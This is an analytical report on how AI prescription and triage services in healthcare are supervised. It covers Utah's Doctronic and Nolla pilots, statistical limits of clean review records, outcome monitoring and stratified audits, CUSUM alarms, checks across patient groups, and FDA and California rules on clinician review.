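In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every renewal is an opportunity to adjust a dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, so patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the law professor Michelle Mello notes that patients who skip the visit also miss a chance for preventive care.

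The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce officials argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. They added that the AI asks the same kinds of questions as a physician, that patients still need regular visits, and that the state could change or cancel the programme if it missed safety benchmarks.

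The first argument applies only to phase one, but the board was worried about renewals without a physician's assessment, which phases two and three allow. Even in phase one, review protects patients only if physicians notice errors, and physicians in the experiment with AI-drafted replies missed two thirds of the faulty ones. The state's other safeguards are more relevant to the later phases, but they need separate evidence.

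Making renewals difficult also carries risk. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Pavelle attributes roughly 30% of these failures to difficulties in getting a prescription. If Doctronic prevented even a small share of them, the benefit could outweigh the harm from a fair number of minor errors. But at three months the state had no robust evidence of benefits, and it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

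The programme has since become more cautious. In May, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. Patients taking those blood thinners would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. The state later confirmed that it had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. It also set up a working group with the board and started an independent review of Doctronic's data, which Mello had criticised it for not planning.

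Doctronic's founders have been more confident than their data justify. Oskowitz told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and matching physicians cannot show that the AI is safer than they are. Seven months into the partnership, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to fully automate refills soon.

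### The newer pilots

Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision, according to the state's FAQ. By then Utah had gone further with other companies. Since October 5, an app from Nolla Health has assessed acne from photographs and issued first prescriptions for eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, then check at least 10% each month.

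Nolla's conditions are stricter than those in Doctronic's original agreement. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that two Utah-licensed physicians review each prescription in the first stage. According to the state's FAQ, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before it can advance. It must also never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that rules out treatment. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must notify the state within 24 hours and return to full review.

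Nolla also met the medical board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval before they reduce human oversight. August AI refills prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness offers pelvic floor therapy. The state has asked the board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

### The rule of three

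Suppose that 250 reviews turn up no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have happened yet. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

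***p* ≈ 3/*n***

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows what a clean record could establish in several cases, and the last column shows how many errors the upper limit would allow in a service the size of the invented one.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper limit | Errors in 1,000,000 contacts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98, as in the Boston trial of AMIE | About 3% | About 30,000 |
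| 250, as in Utah's first phase | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250, as in Utah's first two phases | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

AMIE probably causes serious problems in fewer than 3% of conversations, perhaps far fewer, but 98 conversations without a safety stop are too few to rule out a 3% rate. The Boston clinic had also screened out emergencies, so the 3% upper limit does not apply to the patients who matter most for triage.

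A short record with no misses is weak evidence that an AI is safe. The AI in the invented service misses one emergency in every 2,000 contacts, or 500 a year. Even if reviewers could detect every miss, they would have an 88% chance of finding none in 250 contacts and a 54% chance of finding none in 1,250.

Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share *d* of all errors, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* clean reviews becomes about 3/(*n* × *d*). If they catch only a third, the limit after 250 clean reviews rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, and establishing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 90,000 clean reviews instead of 30,000.

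A service should also plan for more than 30,000 cases because even a good system may make a serious error in that many. An AI that makes one serious error in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without one. The test can continue after an error, but the first raises the number of cases needed to about 47,000, and a second raises it to about 63,000.

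These numbers are manageable for a large service. The hypothetical service receives 30,000 contacts in 11 days, and reviewing them takes 2,000 hours, or one and a quarter clinicians for a year. A clinic with 10,000 contacts a year would take three years to receive that many. Confirming that no emergency was missed is harder, because a reviewer can't see one that the patient never described. The service would have to contact patients afterwards or check hospital records, and it couldn't count patients who don't respond as safe.

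### When earlier evidence stops counting

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble those already reviewed. Yamin and colleagues found that models differ widely in how readily they refer patients, so a new model version can break that assumption even if it scores better on average. The AMIE team changed models after 50 conversations, so each version handled only about half of the problem-free conversations, which raises the upper limit from about 3% to about 6%.

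Changes to instructions or thresholds, including the tuning that Oskowitz described, have the same effect. TechTarget reports that Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again.

Starting again from zero after every update would be excessive, since much of the system's behaviour will not have changed. A service could run the new version on 30,000 stored conversations and have clinicians review only those where its advice differs from the old version's. If 2% differ, clinicians would have 600 conversations to review, which would take 40 hours. But the test would miss mistakes that both versions make, and the stored conversations contain only the answers to the old version's questions. The new version would still need a period of full review with real patients.

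Evidence from one group of patients may also be a poor guide to another. Suppose 30,000 clean contacts include 1,000 pregnant women. The upper limit is 1 in 10,000 for the whole group but 3 in 1,000 for pregnant women, 30 times as high. Early users can also differ from later ones in ways nobody has recorded. Utah's office gives self-selection as one reason it cannot yet characterise the safety of AI renewals with confidence.

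Utah's switch to separate medication groups is therefore an improvement, since reviewers would learn almost nothing about blood thinners from 250 vitamin D renewals. But the groups may still be too broad. The agreement puts low-risk aspirin in the same group as apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, for which the office wants extra checks. If 200 of the 250 reviews in that group were for aspirin, only 50 would cover the other three drugs. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 50, the upper limit on the error rate would be 6%.

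### Utah's thresholds and the AMA's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, has been sceptical of these pilots. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising on their own should have to meet very high standards and that he did not think they could. However, on October 13, 2026, the AMA published a framework that leaves that possibility open. Its central principle, quoted in a National Law Review summary co-written by Aarathi Kallur, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." Under the framework, that authority can also change as the evidence, risk or technology changes.

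The nonbinding framework covers what clinical function the AI performs; what evidence shows that it can do so, and what happens if it fails; what it may do, and under whose oversight; and who is accountable. The evidence should be more rigorous where failure would do more harm, and health care providers should keep reassessing both the evidence and the AI's authority.

Utah's programme does well on the first question because renewing a listed drug is a narrow task with clear limits, whereas a triage service has to deal with whatever the patient writes. Utah also reduces oversight in stages and can stop a pilot at any time, as the AMA's principle suggests.

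The evidence requirements are less convincing. Doctronic needs 250 reviewed prescriptions per group whether the drug is an antihistamine or a blood thinner. The extra visits and blood tests the office proposed would partly make up for this, but a higher-risk group should also need more reviews before it advances. Nolla's requirement of 100 patients is even smaller, but easier to defend because the most likely side effects of its creams are redness, dryness and peeling.

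The result of an agreement test also depends on who judges the cases and how disagreements are counted. If the state applied Nolla's 95% requirement to Doctronic, the AI would fail on the first physicians' 91% agreement but pass on the 97% that includes second opinions. A regulator therefore has to specify both in advance.

A 95% agreement rate would be nearly useless on its own for triage, because an AI that treated no case as an emergency would still reach 99% in the invented service. The service would also need a separate limit on missed emergencies. Nolla's rule that the AI must never miss a hard stop is closer to what triage needs, although 500 patients without such a miss would still leave an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of misses per patient.

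The AMA's principle also implies that an AI can lose authority. Nolla's return to full review after a severe adverse event is an example. Under Doctronic's original agreement, the state can end the programme or demand a plan to fix problems, but no event automatically restores full review.

### Which reviews to give up first

The invented service could review every escalation and only some of the other contacts. Suppose 300,000 of its 842,000 non-escalated contacts concern mild rashes, colds and similar complaints, and include 15 of the 500 missed emergencies. Suppose also that reviewers again catch 40% of the misses.

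| Non-escalated contacts | Missed emergencies | Clinicians needed for review | Patients whom review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 low-risk | 15 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 542,000 others | 485 | 22.6 | 194 |

Ending review of the low-risk group would free more than a third of the reviewers, but about six patients a year would lose the protection review gives them. That loss isn't trivial, but the freed clinicians could probably help more people by answering escalations faster.

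The service would first have to show that the group is low-risk. Showing that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 47,000 to 63,000 reviews, because at the assumed rate of 1 in 20,000 the test would probably find one or two misses. At 300,000 contacts a year, that takes two to three months. The service would also have to define the group by what patients report, not by the AI's estimate of risk. Otherwise, the mistakes the AI was most confident about would be the first to go unreviewed.

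Finally, a service that stops reviewing needs a way to start again. Restoring full review of the low-risk group would take 12.5 clinicians, who by then would have moved to other work or left. Unless the service keeps enough clinicians in reserve, it should plan to stop giving AI advice on those complaints until it can staff the review.

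## How quality is monitored across a large population

Once clinicians stop reading most of the AI's advice, the service needs another way to check whether that advice is still safe. The hypothetical service misses 500 emergencies a year, and its records show each one as a minor complaint. To find them, the service has to learn what happened to its patients afterwards or have someone review the conversations.

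### How little complaints reveal

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where an LLM called AI Consult reads clinicians' notes during visits and warns them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Over ten weeks, staff filed 12 patient safety reports. Independent physicians rated a random sample of the visits, and their ratings imply that about half of the visits had a clinically meaningful treatment error. Most of these errors probably did little damage, but there was less than one report for every thousand errors.

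Patients' reactions can also be a misleading measure of quality. Patients who the raters thought had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere after a visit (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drug they wanted. Similarly, someone with early appendicitis may be pleased with mistaken advice to stay at home.

Reports are still useful because staff can investigate each one in detail. Two of Penda's 12 reports concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool was running in the background and had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. The other patient who died was a baby with low oxygen. AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen, but Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alert, because the software did not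 yet record that. A triage service should therefore log what each patient and clinician saw, as well as what the AI produced.

### Why checking only escalations makes the AI look perfect

Clinicians at the invented service review all 158,000 escalated cases and find 9,500 emergencies. They do not see the 500 emergencies the AI missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If 50 of those 500 patients later complain or come back, it appears to be 99.5%. The true figure is 95%, because the AI caught 9,500 of 10,000 emergencies. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it arises when the result of a test affects whether anyone checks that result.

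The bias also pushes the service toward escalating too few patients. Its clinicians see 148,500 unnecessary escalations a year and hardly any misses, so nearly all their feedback will be that the AI is too cautious.

In Basu and colleagues' study of Medicaid patients' messages, physicians judged every message. If they had read only the ones GPT-5.5 flagged, they would not have found any of the 112 hazards it missed.

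### Linking contacts to what happened next

A better system would first link every contact, escalated or not, to later emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. England can do this at scale because patients have a national NHS number. Sexton and colleagues used this number and dates of birth to match NHS 111 calls to hospital records. They counted a call as possible under-triage if the clinician judged that the patient did not need care within six hours, but within 24 hours a hospital admitted the patient or an emergency department put them in one of its two most urgent categories. They found 1,725 such calls (1.7%).

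Linkage produces a list of cases for a clinician to read, because an admission does not prove that the advice was wrong. Of the 1,477 possibly under-triaged patients admitted to hospital, 63% went home within a day, and 7% of those short stays were planned. Other patients may have become much worse after a call that the clinician handled well.

The length of follow-up matters too. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who called NHS 111 in the first months of the pandemic. Within 30 days, about 1,200 had died or needed organ support, but only 320 of these events happened in the first 72 hours and 670 in the first week. NHS 111 had advised 310 of the 1,200 to care for themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment. A short follow-up period would have missed most of the serious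 outcomes, but a long one includes deaths that no triage system could have foreseen. A service can use several periods for different purposes:

| Event after the contact | Period | How the service uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visit | 48 hours | Early signal, with many harmless visits |
| Unplanned hospital admission | 7 days | Stronger signal of a missed emergency |
| Death or intensive care | 30 days | A clinician reviews every case |
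| Another contact about the same problem | 7 days | Sign that the first advice may not have worked |

Some evidence supports the last row. Among patients with a serious outcome, those who had called three or more times had about four times the odds of having received non-urgent advice on the first call. Marincowitz and colleagues reported this finding to the telephone service so that it could treat repeated calls as a warning sign.

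Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, analysed 3.6 million calls and found that 11% of patients told to care for themselves or seek primary care went to an emergency department anyway. The invented service's patients are probably less ill. If they went at a quarter of that rate, about 23,000 of the patients it did not escalate would make an emergency visit, and at most 500 of those would be missed emergencies. Reviewing all 23,000 cases at four minutes each would require about one full-time clinician.

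Monitoring data should also include people who give up before they get advice. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) reports that nearly 18% of the 20.6 million calls to NHS 111 each year end before the caller speaks to an adviser. A chatbot service that records only completed conversations would have no data on what happened to the patients who stopped typing.

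American services have no national patient number, so they would have to combine insurance claims, hospital records and calls to patients. Calls work only if someone keeps trying. About 39% of the patients in Penda's 2025 study responded to a routine call after eight days. A later trial at the same clinics, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, lost track of only about 1%. The researchers called on days 3 and 14 and tried again every day if nobody answered, but they had also excluded patients who did not want follow-up calls.

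### Auditing the cases nobody escalated

Linkage misses patients who stayed at home and recovered by luck, or who went to a hospital not covered by the data. The next step is therefore for clinicians to read a sample of the conversations that were not escalated.

A simple random sample is a slow way to find rare mistakes. With 500 misses among 842,000 contacts, a sample of 1,000 would contain 0.6 misses on average and have about a 45% chance of containing any. Suppose a risk score based on age, symptoms and other illnesses picks out the riskiest 5% of contacts, and these include 60% of the misses. That is 300 misses among 42,100 contacts, so auditing 1,000 of them should find about seven.

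Those seven are useful for learning what goes wrong, but they say nothing about the 200 misses among the other 799,900 contacts. The service has to audit both groups and weight the results:

**estimated misses = *N*₁ × (*x*₁ / *n*₁) + *N*₂ × (*x*₂ / *n*₂)**

In each group, *N* is the number of contacts, *n* the number audited and *x* the number of misses that the auditors find. Half a full-time clinician could carry out 12,000 audits a year at four minutes each, with a typical result like this:

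| | Riskiest 5% | Other 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-escalated contacts (*N*) | 42,100 | 799,900 |
| Contacts audited (*n*) | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Misses found (*x*) | 21 | 2 |
| Contacts that each audit represents | 14 | 89 |
| Estimated misses | 295 | 178 |

The estimated total is 473 misses, close to the true 500. Without weighting, the 23 misses in 12,000 audits would give an estimate of about 1,600, because the sample includes so many risky cases.

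The estimate is still rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 280 to 960 misses, which puts the AI's sensitivity between about 91% and 97%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two misses in the larger group, since one more there would have added 89 to the estimated total. Stratified sampling finds many more mistakes to learn from, but it makes the overall rate only somewhat more precise.

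The risk score may also be worse than this example assumes. In the Medicaid study, 6% of the messages were flagged by at least seven of the 13 tools, and these contained only 18% of the hazards. If the invented service's riskiest 5% held 18% of its misses, 1,000 audits in that group would find about two misses instead of seven.

Auditors should not see the AI's disposition, and they need a narrow question. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Physicians in the Medicaid study judged whether a message contained a hazard and reached a kappa of 0.82. Penda's physician raters judged whether each part of a visit contained a meaningful error and reached 0.22 to 0.29. The two groups differed in other ways, but "Did this patient need care today?" is probably a better audit question than "How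 good was this advice?"

Auditors also miss errors. If they catch 80% of the errors planted to test them, the service should divide its estimate of misses by 0.8, which raises it from 473 to about 590.

### Spotting a change early

Suppose that record linkage and clinicians' reviews normally confirm 20 missed emergencies a month, a little under half of the true number. A control chart plots this count over time and marks the range expected from chance. For rare events, the usual limits are three times the square root of the average above and below it, here about 7 and 33. A month with 40 confirmed misses would fall outside the limits immediately, but a lasting rise to 30 a month could stay within them for months.

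A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects smaller lasting changes by adding them up. Each month, the service takes the previous total, adds the new count and subtracts 25, which is halfway between the normal 20 and the 30 that it wants to detect. If the result is negative, it becomes zero. In this example, the service switches to a new model after the third month:

| Month | Confirmed misses | CUSUM |
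|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 29 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 10 |
| 6 | 28 | 13 |

With an alarm limit of 10, the CUSUM raises the alarm in month 6, although no single month reached the control chart's upper limit of 33. If the true rate stayed at 20, a false alarm would occur only about once in 40 years. A limit of 5 would have caught the change a month earlier, but would raise a false alarm about every five years. The lower limit seems better because a late alarm means missed emergencies, while a false one means some extra reviewing.

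Even the chart with the higher limit is slow. By the end of month 6, the service has confirmed 28 more misses than usual, which suggests that nearly 60 more patients have had an emergency missed. After an update, the service should also watch the number of escalations, which responds within a day. Escalations normally number 433 a day and would rarely fall below about 370 by chance. A sudden drop to 350 is a good reason to pause the rollout and read some of the cases, though it doesn't prove that the new model is missing emergencies.

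Before the switch, the service can run the new model in shadow mode, as Penda did with clinicians who had no access to AI Consult. The new model receives live conversations and the service records its advice, but patients see only the old model's advice. Clinicians then review the cases where the two disagree. After the switch, the CUSUM should restart from zero but keep the old baseline of 20. If the service recalculated the baseline from the new model's first months, a worse model would quickly look normal.

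### When to restrict or suspend the service

A chart protects patients only if someone has to act on it. The service should set its limits before launch, because once a number looks bad there will nearly always be a plausible reason to wait another month. These are illustrative:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A death or lasting injury after advice that may not have been urgent enough | A clinician reviews the case within a day. Until the cause is clear, clinicians approve all advice on that complaint. |
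| CUSUM above its limit | The service returns to the previous model, or to review before release, and audits 1,000 recent contacts. |
| Estimated sensitivity below 90% | The AI stops giving advice, and every patient speaks to a clinician. |
| Outcomes unknown for more than 10% of contacts | Clinicians review more cases until the data recover. |

The last row matters because missing data can make a service look safer. If a hospital stops sending records, the number of confirmed misses falls.

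The people who run the service also have an interest in keeping it open, so someone else should be able to stop it. The later Penda trial had an independent safety board, which held an early review after the first 1,000 patients. It could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial, and the researchers had to report every serious adverse event to it within 48 hours.

### Results for each group of patients

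A service can be safe on average and still fail one group badly. Suppose that 2% of the invented service's contacts are in Spanish, and that the AI recognises only 85% of those patients' emergencies. It would miss 30 of their 200 emergencies instead of 10, but total misses would rise only from 500 to 520, a change too small to detect on any overall chart. If the 12,000 audits were spread evenly, about 240 would cover Spanish conversations, and those would probably find no misses.

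The service has to oversample a group such as Spanish speakers. Auditing 5,000 of the Spanish conversations would find about nine missed emergencies if the AI's sensitivity were 85% and about three if it were 95%. The audits would take a little over 330 hours, and weighting would keep the extra ones from distorting the overall estimate. Another check takes less work. The service can use hospital records to identify Spanish speakers who had an emergency, then calculate the share the AI had escalated. This leaves out anyone who never reached a hospital.

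An audit of an earlier version of AI Consult shows how a proportional sample can include too few patients from a small group to measure their risk reliably. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records, sampled in proportion to the number of patients in each age group. They found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of all the records, but in none of those for the 14 patients aged 60 or over. With so few patients, the true rate for that age group could have been as high as 19%.

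Basu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about any group with fewer than 30 hazards. In their study, 3.7% of patients were Hispanic. At the average hazard rate, a proportional sample would have needed nearly 10,000 messages to include 30 hazards involving Hispanic patients.

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating whenever sensitivity differs by more than five percentage points between groups or falls below 80% in any group. In their made-up example, sensitivity is 90% for white patients in the least deprived areas and 69% for ethnic minority patients in the most deprived areas. Looking at ethnicity or deprivation alone would show a smaller gap.

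These limits are sensible, but they will often produce false alarms in small groups. If two groups each have 80 emergencies and the AI's true sensitivity is 90% for both, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five points about one time in four. Alamoudi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the uncertainty alongside the gap. The first response to a flag should be to take a larger sample from the group, unless the gap is so large that waiting would be reckless.

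A service can compare quality between patient groups only if it records which groups its patients belong to. Marincowitz and colleagues left ethnicity out of their analysis because it was missing for 22% of patients, and for 34% of those who died or needed organ support. Services usually record age, but often not language or disability. They could ask patients at registration which language they prefer, whether they use a screen reader and whether someone else types for them.

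### Better decisions but no clear change in outcomes

Researchers have studied AI Consult more closely than most LLM tools in primary care, and their results show how hard it is to prove that better decisions lead to better outcomes. The results do not show whether AI triage is safe, because AI Consult advises clinicians who see their patients in person and does not triage patients.

In the 2025 study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, Penda gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of their patients did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that chance could easily explain.

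The *Nature Medicine* trial began four days after that study ended. It tested an almost identical version of the tool at the same clinic chain, and some Penda staff worked on both studies. The trial is therefore a more rigorous follow-up, but it does not show whether the results would hold elsewhere. OpenAI provided computing credits for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

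A trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and analysed results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups came from different mixes of clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other.

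Clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But raters in both studies judged quality from the notes, and in the first study AI Consult also led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. A triage service that grades only its transcripts could also mistake better documentation for better care.

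The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in events this rare could take more than 100,000 patients, and they warn that finding no difference doesn't show the two groups were equally safe. By a standard calculation, if 0.35% of patients normally die or are admitted to hospital and a tool prevents a quarter of these events, a trial needs about 125,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more if outcomes vary between clinicians.

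That was too many for Penda, but the hypothetical service receives 125,000 contacts in about six and a half weeks. A service of that size could randomly assign patients to two versions of its AI and compare the two groups' outcomes through linked records.

Penda also tracked a faster measure, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. After managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, it fell to 20% among those with the tool. The measure is related to quality, since the raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended in red and 21% of those that ended in green. But the error rate in green visits is far too high for a service to rely on the colour alone.

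### Whether AI can do the auditing

An AI grader could read all 842,000 non-escalated conversations, which no team of clinicians could feasibly do. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as their physician raters. The models agreed with physicians about whether history-taking contained an error (kappa of 0.28 and 0.31) slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (0.26), but agreement was low in all three cases.

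The model graders also rated AI Consult more favorably than physicians did. Physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 22% for GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% for o3's. For diagnostic errors and tests, the models' results were closer to the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that LLMs rate highly. AI Consult also ran on a model from the same company as the graders, so they may share some of its biases.

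For triage, the main danger is that the grader misses the same emergencies as the AI it checks. AI checkers are also poor at noticing missing facts, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes. The safest use is to have the grader sort which cases clinicians read first. The cases it flags can serve as the high-risk group in the audit formula, with clinicians still reading a random sample of the rest. Auditing only the flagged cases would reintroduce verification bias.

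### What services publish about harm

Penda has published its safety reports, including the two deaths, which seems unusual. Care Connect, PatientGPT and Counsel do not seem to have published how often patients their AI did not escalate turned out to need emergency care. Counsel's figure of 96% of issues resolved without escalation measures how much work the AI does, and it could rise if the AI missed more emergencies.

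Research has the same gap. Alamoudi and colleagues write that few studies describe regular checks after launch, break down results by group or report incidents systematically. The team that audited the earlier version of AI Consult doubts that companies will monitor continuously unless regulators require it.

A useful public report would give the estimated number of missed emergencies, its margin of error and the share of patients whose outcomes are known. For the invented service, it might report 473 misses (range 280 to 960) among 842,000 contacts that were not escalated, with outcomes known for 93% of patients.

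## What law and professional bodies require of supervision

Most legal rules on medical AI require something easier to prove than effective review, such as a clinician having approved the advice or had the chance to check it. A service can comply with several of these rules even if its reviewers miss most of the AI's errors. Planted errors and audits can show whether a clinician's review catches mistakes.

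### Products and practitioners in American law

In the United States, the federal government regulates medical products and the states regulate the people who practise medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, which can be software alone. State boards license physicians and can discipline them for careless work.

An AI that tells patients what to do next is a product doing part of a doctor's job, so both device law and the rules on medical practice could apply. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which Utah regulates, according to ABC News. Some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority, and the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. Utah's waiver can lift the state's own rules on who may renew a prescription, but not federal device law.

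### Software whose reasoning a clinician can check

In 2016, Congress exempted some software from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
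3. It supports a health care professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It is meant to let that professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, without relying mainly on them.

The fourth condition concerns whether the software makes independent review possible, not whether clinicians carry it out. Software that shows the transcript, the relevant guideline and any missing facts could therefore qualify even if physicians approve most cases without scrolling down. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting in March, confirms that tools built on LLMs can qualify. An official said the agency had no specific advice on which usability tests would demonstrate independent review, though it might ask for such tests in doubtful cases.

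The FDA warns in the guidance that urgency makes automation bias worse, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it does regulate software that recommends one for back pain after an accident.

That distinction is hard to apply to triage, because the AI has to find out whether a case is urgent. The same program might recommend a routine appointment for one patient's headache and an ambulance for another's. A company could hardly claim that only the first recommendation was part of the program's intended use.

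*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. That criticism is fair, but newer experiments, including those with mammograms and with ChatGPT's faulty diagnoses, support the FDA's concern. The evidence on urgency is more mixed, since a time limit had only some of the expected effects on pathologists.

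### Advice that goes straight to the patient

Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third condition, so it counts as a device, but the FDA will not necessarily regulate it. The agency publishes a list of software that may meet the definition of a device but poses such a low risk that the agency does not intend to enforce the rules. The list includes symptom questionnaires that recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility, which is very close to the definition of triage.

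This entry describes simple symptom checkers well, but it is much less clear whether it covers an LLM that interviews a patient and then advises against going to hospital. Companies have an interest in reading it broadly. If the entry applies, federal law might require less evidence for software that advises patients directly than for software that gives a doctor urgent advice. That would be strange, since a doctor is better able than a patient to notice a mistake.

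The FDA has cleared at least one device in which an LLM talks to patients. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) describes UpDoc, which collects information from people with type 2 diabetes by voice or chat and gives them new instructions under a treatment plan their clinician has set. The agency cleared it in December 2025, and the company calls it the first of its kind. Yet PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* quotes an FDA spokesperson as saying the agency has not authorised any AI chatbots. The spokesperson may have meant chatbots that diagnose or prescribe on their own, which UpDoc does not do. Its clearance is therefore a poor precedent for triage, which begins before a clinician has made any decisions.

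In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper rates risk by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be and how independently the software acts. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the levels of independence range from giving information that does not direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that patient-facing functions may need stronger controls because patients are less able to spot errors.

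If supervised software gets a lower risk rating than autonomous software, companies will want to call their software supervised. The FDA would then need to ask how often the reviewers catch errors. Otherwise, software with a nominal reviewer could get the same lower rating as software with a careful one.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not change any requirements for now, as it states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not say which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. For triage, this would make sense only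 if the monitoring covered patients whom the AI did not escalate.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires clinics and other health facilities to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The message must also explain how to reach a human. These requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

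The law does not require a review, since a clinic can display the notice instead. It also does not define a review, set a minimum time for one, or require the reviewer to be a physician or keep a record.

An earlier draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030* (2024), proposed labeling reviewed messages as both generated by AI and reviewed by a human. Patients would have received more information, and clinics would have had less to gain from a quick review.

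Under the final law, a company that thinks the notice puts patients off can remove it by having someone read the messages. In the hypothetical service, reading the 842,000 non-escalated cases would take about 35 full-time clinicians at four minutes per case, or one and a half at ten seconds. Both review times qualify for the exemption, unless a court decides that ten seconds is too short to count as reading. A law firm warns on LexBlog that review could become a rubber stamp and that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

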